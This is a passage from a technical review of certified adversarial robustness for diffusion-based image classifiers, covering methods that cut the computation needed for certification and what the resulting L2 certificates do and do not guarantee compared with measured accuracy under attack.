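Certifying one image with the most accurate CIFAR-10 version therefore takes about a day, as it does on ImageNet. Certifying 512 images at one noise level takes about 1.6 GPU-years. With the 100,000 votes that rival methods used, each image would take 11 days.

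### Scoring every class in one pass

The most direct way to save time is to remove the factor K. The denoising network normally takes the class label as an input and ends in a layer with three outputs per pixel, one for each colour. Chen and colleagues' "multi-head diffusion" changes the last layer to produce 3 × K outputs per pixel, so that one evaluation gives a prediction for every class. This takes T evaluations per image instead of K × T, but it requires training a new network.

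The multi-head network was difficult to train. With the usual denoising loss, it generated images about as well as the original but classified only 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. All classes in this network share the same internal features until the last layer, whereas the label in an ordinary class-conditional network can influence the whole calculation. The multi-head network's predictions for different classes were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. Exaggerating the effect of the label, a standard technique in image generation, did not help. Training with cross-entropy separated the classes, but test accuracy reached only 82.48% and robust accuracy was 0%.

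The multi-head network worked when trained by distillation, meaning that it learned to reproduce the outputs of the original network. For each noisy training image, the original network makes a prediction under every label, and the multi-head network learns to match them all. This preserves the differences between classes that the original network has learned. On ImageNet, it would take a lot of computation, because each training image would need a thousand predictions from the original network.

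The next table shows how the changes affected the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). It also includes a speedup to likelihood maximization, the step that makes an image more plausible before classification. The slower version computes the denoising error at all noise levels in each of its five rounds, while the faster one uses a single random level per round.

| Version | Seconds | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
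| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All noise levels in each round | 12.26 | 93.16% | 73.24% | 80.27% |
| One random level per round | 9.86 | 88.18% | 80.07% | 84.76% |
| One random level per round, multi-head network | 1.43 | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the multi-head network makes the classifier about seven times faster but lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points under the L∞ attack and 2.7 under the L2 attack. They nevertheless write that robustness and accuracy remain intact. The differences are not large for 512 images, but both go in the same direction. RDC's headline result of 75.67% comes from the faster version, so the slower one may be somewhat more robust.

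Using one random noise level per round in likelihood maximization appears to both save time and improve robustness. Chen and colleagues attribute the added robustness to the extra randomness, which they say smooths out small irregularities that an attacker could use. But the effect is suspiciously large. In front of an ordinary classifier, likelihood maximization gave 71.68% accuracy under the L∞ attack with one random level per round, and 2.34% with all levels. Randomness can also make an attack less effective without making the classifier more robust, and Chen and colleagues checked for this on only 64 images.

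In their 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues did not use the multi-head network because they wanted a method that works with an existing diffusion model. With the multi-head network, a CIFAR-10 certificate from 100 noise levels and 10,000 votes would take 10⁶ evaluations, or roughly a quarter of an hour. However, any loss of accuracy on noisy copies would reduce the certified radius.

### Using fewer noise levels

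Reducing T requires no training. In 2023, Chen and colleagues tried this with the plain diffusion classifier, keeping either the lowest noise levels or evenly spaced ones. On the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, clean accuracy hardly changed even when they removed most levels, but accuracy under an L∞ attack fell substantially with both methods.

They attribute the fall to a weaker link between the score and the log-likelihood. There may also be a simpler cause. On most clean images, the correct class leads by enough that a rough estimate of the scores still gives the right label. An attack removes much of that lead, so a small error in the estimate can change the label. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many noise levels one can drop.

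The loss from using fewer noise levels is easier to see with a certificate, because certified accuracy falls, as it did when APNDC used 100 levels instead of 1,000. With the unsmoothed classifier, the loss is visible only under attack.

### Using the same noise for every class

In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that they could cut the number of noise levels much further by scoring all classes at each level on the same noisy image. Eight levels were then enough to keep clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They had previously drawn separate noise for each class, so one class might get an easier noisy image than another.

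To see why sharing helps, let e_A and e_B be the measured errors of classes A and B at one noise level. The classifier only needs their difference, whose variance is

Var(e_A − e_B) = Var(e_A) + Var(e_B) − 2 Cov(e_A, e_B).

With shared noise, an image that is hard to denoise under one label is usually hard under the other, so most of the variation cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. If each error has standard deviation s and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − ρ). With separate noise, ρ is zero and the variance is 2s².

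Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the average error per pixel value is 0.0100 for "cat" and 0.0103 for "truck", and that each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.0010. With separate noise for each class, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.0014, almost five times the true gap of 0.0003. If the measurements are normally distributed, one comparison picks the right class only 58% of the time. If shared noise gives a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of the difference drops to 0.00014, and one comparison is right 98% of the time. Matching that reliability with separate noise would require averaging a hundred comparisons.

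The 2023 experiments found no benefit from shared noise because they averaged over all the noise levels, which already made the estimates precise. Sharing matters when there are only a few levels. *Just Leaf It* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2024) also describes zero-shot diffusion classifiers as using a fixed set of noise samples for all classes, so the idea isn't specific to certification.

Using the same noise at different noise levels as well did not help. It doesn't make the comparison between two classes at any one level more precise, and an unlucky draw then affects every level, whereas errors from separate draws can average out.

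### Discarding unlikely classes

For ImageNet, the largest saving comes from not scoring every class in full. Most of the thousand labels are obviously wrong for any given photograph, and a rough score is enough to reject them. Chen and colleagues call their method sift-and-refine, and use it for all their ImageNet certificates:

1. Start with all K classes as candidates.
2. Compute the denoising error of every candidate at one noise level.
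3. Find the candidate with the smallest error, and discard any whose error is larger by more than a fixed threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at a few more noise levels.
5. Reset the scores of the remaining candidates, add up their errors over a larger set of noise levels, and return the class with the smallest total.

The amount of work depends on the image. If one class clearly fits best, few candidates remain after the first steps, but a photograph that could show any of thirty dog breeds takes longer. The average of about 100 seconds per vote corresponds to some 3,300 evaluations, compared with 100,000 for scoring every class. That is enough, for example, to evaluate all thousand classes once and then fully score 23 remaining candidates.

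In the introduction to their paper, Chen and colleagues claim a thousandfold reduction in computation on ImageNet. The running times show a reduction of about 30 times from sift-and-refine. Using 100 noise levels instead of 1,000 would account for another factor of ten, for a total reduction of only about 300 times.

One unlucky noise sample can permanently eliminate the correct class. Shared noise makes this less likely because all candidates are compared on the same noisy image. If it does happen, the correct class loses a vote, but the certificate remains valid.

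Chen and colleagues also tested a version called progressive class selection, which replaces the threshold with a fixed schedule. One schedule scores 1,000 classes at 2 noise levels, the best 400 at 3 more, the best 80 at another 20, and the best 40 at a final 25. The cost is

1,000 × 2 + 400 × 3 + 80 × 20 + 40 × 25 = 5,800 evaluations,

instead of 50,000 for all classes at all 50 levels. This schedule classified 58.00% of clean ImageNet images correctly. The best of 16 schedules reached 59.18% with 5,700 evaluations, and the worst 54.10% with 4,569.

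Using more evaluations did not reliably help, as the schedule with the most, 8,000, reached only 56.05%. It chose 100 classes after just eight noise levels and kept them all until the last stage. Chen and colleagues conclude that starting with very few noise levels and many classes works best. The percentages are consistent with a test on 512 images, which would give a margin of error of about four points, so most of the differences are too small to rank the schedules. The 59.18% is also probably slightly too high because it is the best of many attempts on the same images.

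### Attempts that did not help

Averaging the error over noise levels approximates an integral. Chen and colleagues tried computing it with Gaussian quadrature, which chooses the points and their weights more carefully than even spacing does and so might need fewer levels. They found no difference in clean or certified accuracy, so the spacing of the levels was evidently not limiting accuracy.

Models that generate images quickly seemed more promising, and in 2023 Chen and colleagues suggested that more efficient diffusion models might reduce the number of noise levels. By 2024, however, they thought it would be difficult to build a classifier from consistency models, which are trained to jump from a noisy image to a clean one in a single step, or from CUD, another accelerated diffusion model. They observed that these models determine what an image shows at high noise levels and only add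 detail at low ones. At low noise, the models' outputs under different labels are therefore too similar to compare, and at high noise, too little of the image is left for an accurate prediction. The researchers gave no accuracy figures to support this explanation.

Consistency models speed up image generation by reducing the number of sequential steps. That reduction doesn't speed up a diffusion classifier, which is slow because it makes many independent comparisons to get a precise score. A faster generator helps only if each of its comparisons separates the classes better, so that fewer are needed.

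### Faster classifiers from other groups

To speed up diffusion classifiers for general use, Shanbhag and colleagues organize the labels in a tree. Their method first compares broad categories such as "animal" and "plant", then looks only at subcategories of the best ones, and finally runs the usual classifier on the remaining labels. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that can take "animal" as a label. The class-conditional models that Chen and colleagues used for certification accept only the classes they were trained on, so the method would need some adaptation to work with them.

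On ImageNet, the usual classifier took 1,600 seconds for the test images of one class and labelled about 65% of them correctly. Keeping the better half of the categories at each level reduced this to 980 seconds with no loss of accuracy. A rule that adapted to the spread of the errors reduced it to 650 seconds but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. With either rule, the correct label was among the top five for 86.3% of images, down from 89.7%, so the tree sometimes discards it. Very broad categories were useless because the error was practically the same for "living thing" and "non-living thing". Shanbhag and colleagues did not test the method under attack or certify any radii.

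*Noise Matters* (Wang and Chen, 2025) reduces the number of noise samples instead. Wang and Chen found that the label often depends on which random noise the classifier draws, which is why earlier methods average over many draws. Their method learns one good noise pattern from a few labelled images per class, and a small extra network adjusts the pattern to each new image. The noise is meant to hide exactly the parts of the image that distinguish the classes, because differences between the labels show up when the model has to fill those parts in.

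On ImageNet, they compared the following versions, all with a single noise level. The hours include training and are for 32 V100 GPUs.

| Noise | Hours | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random pattern | 30.6 | 17.34% |
| Five random patterns, averaged | 153.0 | 25.94% |
| Learned pattern, 4 training images per class | 32.2 | 26.34% |
| Learned pattern, 16 training images per class | 37.0 | 29.13% |

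The learned noise is as accurate as averaging over five random patterns and takes about a fifth of the time, though the accuracies are all low. Wang and Chen also tried Rectified Flow, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to generate images along straighter paths. With one random pattern, it classified 70.15% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 47.30% for the original model. Some models built for efficient generation can therefore be good classifiers, although the results with consistency models were discouraging.

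Their main experiments include no attacks or certificates, and the method may well do poorly under attack. An attacker who knows the learned noise can target it directly, without accounting for random draws. The proof of Theorem 3.1 would also no longer apply, because it depends on averaging over Gaussian noise. One could still use the method inside randomized smoothing, but the learned noise would have to work on images that are already noisy.

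Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, replace the diffusion model with a visual autoregressive model, which represents an image as a series of discrete symbols (tokens) on grids of increasing resolution. The model predicts each grid from the coarser ones before it, and multiplying the probabilities of the image's actual tokens gives the likelihood of the whole series. This takes only one network evaluation per class, since there are no noise levels to average over.

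Their classifier, A-VARC+, also uses little computation to discard unlikely classes. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues' zero-shot diffusion classifier scored every class with 25 noise samples and then the best five with 250. A-VARC+ instead makes its first selection from the coarsest grids. The first five grids contain 55 of the 680 tokens, which is often enough to distinguish a fish from a hen. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, A-VARC+ came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with 89 times less computation.

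The paper does not list tests against attacks or certified radii among its contributions. It reports that adding a little noise to the internal representation of an image changed 69% of the image's tokens, although the reconstructed picture looked almost the same. The likelihood also changed noticeably, so the classifier adds up likelihoods over several slightly noisy versions. An attacker could probably exploit this sensitivity. A-VARC+ was also less robust to changes in the type of image than diffusion classifiers reportedly are.

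The 89-fold saving would not carry over directly to certificates. The autoregressive model was trained on clean images, so unlike a diffusion model, it would presumably need a denoiser to handle Gaussian noise. This would make it another denoise-then-classify method, but with a generative classifier instead of the usual discriminative one. It might still be worth trying, since a single denoising pass would add little computation.

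### When the cost might be acceptable

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the running time limits real-world use and describe the benefits as "primarily theoretical". They recommend the plain diffusion classifier over EPNDC and APNDC for practical applications because they expect it to actually be more robust, although its proven radius is smaller. It also takes much less compute, as it needs only one prediction per image.

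This judgement seems right for any system that has to certify images as they arrive. At a day per image, a single graphics card could certify about 365 images a year. Certification is more practical for work that can happen offline. A developer can estimate a classifier's certified accuracy from a few hundred test images, and has to do so only once for each version of the model. Because the votes are independent, 100 graphics cards could complete the 1.6 GPU-years of computation for 512 ImageNet images in about six days.

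Tasks with few classes also take less computation. With two classes, 100 noise levels and 10,000 votes, a certificate takes 2 × 10⁶ evaluations, or about half an hour for images the size of CIFAR-10's. If a small radius is enough, using 1,000 votes instead of 10,000 cuts the time to about three minutes. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.25 with fewer votes requires only a slightly larger majority, so few images lose their certificate. That might be practical for checking a small number of important images, if small images show enough detail for the task. The single denoising pass would still be hundreds of times faster, so the extra time is worthwhile only if the diffusion classifier certifies noticeably more of those images.

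## What the guarantee covers, and how far it falls short of measured robustness

A certificate from a noised diffusion classifier applies to one image. APNDC's certified accuracy of 70.7% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 comes from certifying test images separately, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a new image. A user would have to certify that image too, which takes hours.

### The exact statement

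The procedure either abstains or returns a label A and a radius R. If it returns them, the smoothed classifier gives label A to every image within L2 distance R of the original, unless the noise drawn during certification was misleading. Chen and colleagues limit the probability of such an error to 0.001 per image, as earlier work did. This probability does not depend on the attacker, and if the certificate is correct, no attack within R can change the majority label, however much computing power it uses.

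Each certificate has only a small chance of being wrong, but the chance that at least one of 512 is wrong could be as high as 40%. To be 99.9% sure that all 512 are correct, the chance of error per image would have to be limited to about two in a million. At σ = 0.25 with 10,000 votes, that would lower the largest certifiable radius from 0.80 to 0.75, so a radius of 0.75 would require a unanimous vote.

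The procedure abstains when the leading class has too small a majority. That class needs about 51.5% of the votes when there are 10,000, and about 55% when there are 1,000, the number used on ImageNet. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure.

The certificate covers the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not the diffusion classifier's answer on the image itself. It also assumes a majority over all possible noise, whereas a system in use takes a limited number of votes. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and a 90% majority, the certified radius was 0.64, and a perturbation of length 0.5 could cut the majority to 61%. A sample of 100 votes would then fail to produce the right majority about 2% of the time. To avoid such errors, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the lead is not statistically significant, but with 100 votes and a 61% majority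 it would abstain most of the time. An attacker who stays within the certified radius may therefore still be able to make the system abstain, even without being able to change its answer.

### A stable label can be wrong

A certificate shows that the classifier's label stays the same for images near the input, but not that the label is correct. A classifier that always answers "cat" would get a valid certificate for every image. Certified accuracy counts the test images whose labels are both certified and correct, which researchers can compute only because they know the correct labels.

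A user who doesn't know an image's correct label can still use the published figures to estimate how often certified labels are right. At σ = 0.25, APNDC labels 91.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and gives a wrong label or abstains on the other 8.8%. It labels 70.7% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Even if the 8.8% all had certificates that large, 89% of the images with such certificates (70.7 out of 79.5) would have the right label. This estimate applies to unaltered images similar to the test set, not to images that an attacker has chosen.

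Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. One of their main reasons, which they call "detection without distinction", is that a certificate does not show whether an image is clean or has been attacked.

A certificate does not show whether an image was altered before the system certified it. Suppose that 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "cat" at σ = 0.5, the rest get "truck", and the boundary between the two is flat. By the smoothing theorem, the certified radius is 0.64. If an attacker moves the image 1.28 units straight across the boundary, 90% of the copies get the label "truck", and the system can give the altered image an equally valid certificate with the same radius.

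The certificate helps if the user knows how far the attacker could have moved the image. Distance is symmetric, so if the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker cannot have moved it by more than 0.5, the original lies within that radius and the classifier gives it the same label. This conclusion depends on the 0.5 limit, which the user cannot verify from the certificate and which nothing forces an attacker to respect in most settings.

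### Converting an L2 radius

Many attacks limit the change to each pixel value, not the total L2 length. To compare the two, suppose that no pixel value changes by more than a. With D pixel values, the L2 length is then at most a√D, so a certified radius R covers every perturbation with

a < R/√D.

For CIFAR-10, √D is about 55.4, so a radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to changes of about 0.009 in every pixel value at once, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. The usual L∞ test allows changes of 8 steps, which can have an L2 norm of up to 1.74. The next table gives the same conversion for the other radii, along with APNDC's best certified accuracy at each.

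| L2 radius | Steps allowed if all 3,072 values change | Values that can change by 8 steps | APNDC certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 63 | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 254 | 70.7% |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 571 | 54.5% |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 1,016 | 38.2% |
| 1.74 | 8 | 3,072 | not reported, at most 38.2% |

The last row follows from the one above it, because certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. With 10,000 votes per image, only the classifier at σ = 1.0 could certify a radius of 1.74, and about 96% of the votes would have to agree.

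ImageNet images at 64 × 64 pixels have four times as many pixel values, so a radius of 0.5 covers changing every value by only 1.15 steps. Changing every value by 8 steps gives a length of 3.48, which exceeds 2.46, the largest radius that can be certified with 1,000 votes at σ = 1.0. The published set-up therefore could not certify any image against the full L∞ attack.

These conversions are worst cases. An L∞ attack may stay within the L2 radius if it changes only some of the pixels, or changes most of them by less than the limit. But L∞ attacks usually push many values to the limit, since the L∞ constraint doesn't penalize doing so.

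### Changes outside the radius

Even harmless changes to an image can exceed the certified radii. Brightening every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 3 steps, about 1% of the full range, gives a change with an L2 length of 0.65. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1.73, because it changes three colour values by the full range. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 10 steps, shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel gives about 2.2. A certificate with radius 0.5 covers none of these changes, although APNDC may still classify the changed images correctly.

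Spatial distortions are a particular problem because they can fall outside the certificate even when a person hardly notices them. The certificate covers a distortion only if the L2 norm of the change in pixel values is within the certified radius, and a one-pixel shift can exceed that radius.

Measured robustness looks much better than the guarantee. In Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests, the plain diffusion classifier had 93.55% accuracy under the spatial attack StAdv, the same as its clean accuracy. But as noted earlier, the attack may not have been working, and nobody has reported the same test on the smoothed vote.

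### Attacked and certified accuracy

At an L2 limit of 0.5, the published figures for CIFAR-10 are as follows. The attacks date from 2023 and the certificates from 2024.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DC, the plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 76.95% | 0% |
| RDC, with likelihood maximization | 89.85% | 82.03% | no proof |
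| APNDC, smoothed | 91.2% | not tested | 70.7% |

The 0% for DC follows from Theorem 3.1, which cannot certify a radius above 0.39. The theorem does not apply to RDC because likelihood maximization changes the image before the classifier scores it.

It is tempting to subtract 70.7 from 76.95 and conclude that the proof misses about 6 points of real robustness, but the two figures belong to different classifiers. DC scores the image itself, while APNDC takes a vote over noisy copies. Only a classifier's own figures limit its true share of robust images:

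- DC: between 0% and 76.95%
- RDC: between 0% and 82.03%
- APNDC: between 70.7% and 91.2%, with clean accuracy as the upper limit because no attack results exist

These ranges overlap, so we can't tell which classifier is the most robust at this limit. APNDC might lose almost no accuracy under a real attack, which would make it more robust than both of the others. But an attacker might also be able to change its predictions easily on many images by going just outside their certified radius.

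APNDC's true robustness is probably above 70.7%, because the smoothing proof assumes the worst case. Chen and colleagues also set pB = 1 − pA, and they think the real figures could be significantly higher as a result, especially on ImageNet, where a thousand classes share the remaining votes. Only an attack on the smoothed classifier would show how much of the gap between 70.7% and 91.2% is due to the proof, and the 2024 paper reports no such experiment. The attack would take a lot of compute because it would need gradients through many votes.

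The upper limits for DC and RDC may be too high. DiffPure's accuracy at the same L2 perturbation limit fell from 80.60% to 75.59% when Chen and colleagues attacked it with exact gradients, and its L∞ accuracy fell by about 26 points under stronger attacks. DC would still be slightly above APNDC's certified accuracy after a 5-point fall, but far below it after a 26-point fall. A fall that large seems unlikely because DC's gradients are much steadier than DiffPure's, but no proof rules it out.

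### Which classifier to deploy

Chen and colleagues recommend the plain diffusion classifier (DC) over the noised diffusion classifiers EPNDC and APNDC for practical use, although DC's average proven radius is only 0.0002 with the usual weights. They argue that DC benefits from comparing the labels on both nearly clean versions of the image, which show fine detail, and very noisy versions, in which the noise hides most of an attack. EPNDC and APNDC use no version cleaner than the noisy copy they have to label.

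The loss of detail lowers accuracy on clean images. DC labels about 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 91.2% for APNDC at σ = 0.25 and 77.3% at the larger σ used for radius 1.0. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for small images with many classes, where even a little noise can make a picture impossible to classify.

DC's small proven radius is weak evidence against this argument, since reweighting the noise levels can raise the radius without making the classifier more robust. There is also no direct evidence for DC's advantage, which Chen and colleagues call intuitive. Using nearly clean images also has a disadvantage, because low noise leaves the attacker's changes nearly intact. DC's accuracy of 35.94% under the L∞ attack suggests that this matters. Every copy that APNDC labels has noise of length 14 or more, which might hide the same perturbation better,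 but nobody has measured this.

A sceptic could object that the case for DC rests on the kind of evidence Chen and colleagues set out to replace, namely good results against the attacks of 2023 and a design that ought to help. A stronger attack could still break DC, and the proof covers too small a radius to rule this out.

A better attack could show that DC is less robust than APNDC. DC kept the correct label under attack on 394 of 512 images (76.95%), and APNDC has certificates for 362 of 512 (70.7%). If a new attack on DC succeeded on 33 more images, APNDC would be more robust at this limit, ignoring differences between the test sets and the small error rate of the certificates. For RDC, the attack would have to succeed on 59 more images. Failed attacks, however many, would not prove that DC is more robust than APNDC. That would require a much better bound for DC, which Chen and colleagues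 name as future work.

The smoothed classifier seems the safer choice for a system that must withstand a determined attacker with a known L2 limit, if the extra computation is acceptable. DC is more sensible where speed and clean accuracy matter and robustness is useful but not required. Neither offers much protection against L∞ attacks of the usual size. RDC has by far the best measured result against those attacks, at 75.67%, but it has no guarantee.

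### Expectations of security

In a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025, Cullen and colleagues also warn that users may expect too much from "guaranteed" robustness, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. The paper is about certification in general, but both points apply to diffusion classifiers.

The strong guarantee in the 2024 paper belongs to a slower classifier that the paper does not recommend for practical use, and the experiments covered small photographs from two standard collections. The paper's title calls diffusion models "certifiably robust classifiers", and its ethics statement mentions autonomous driving, medical diagnostics and financial fraud detection as areas that could benefit. A reader who saw only the title and the ethics statement could easily believe that a diffusion classifier is ready to protect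 a car's camera.

A practitioner would first need to know how large a radius is enough. The usual values of 0.25 to 1.0 make papers comparable, but they are not based on a study of what attackers can do. An attacker could make much larger changes if no person will inspect the image.

There appears to be no published reply to the position paper. One could fairly defend the mathematics by saying that certificates were never meant to detect attacks or guarantee correct labels, and that a proof for small perturbations is still better than none. Chen and colleagues claim no more than this in their theorems. This defence does not answer the objection about security, because attackers can choose a larger perturbation or one of a different kind.
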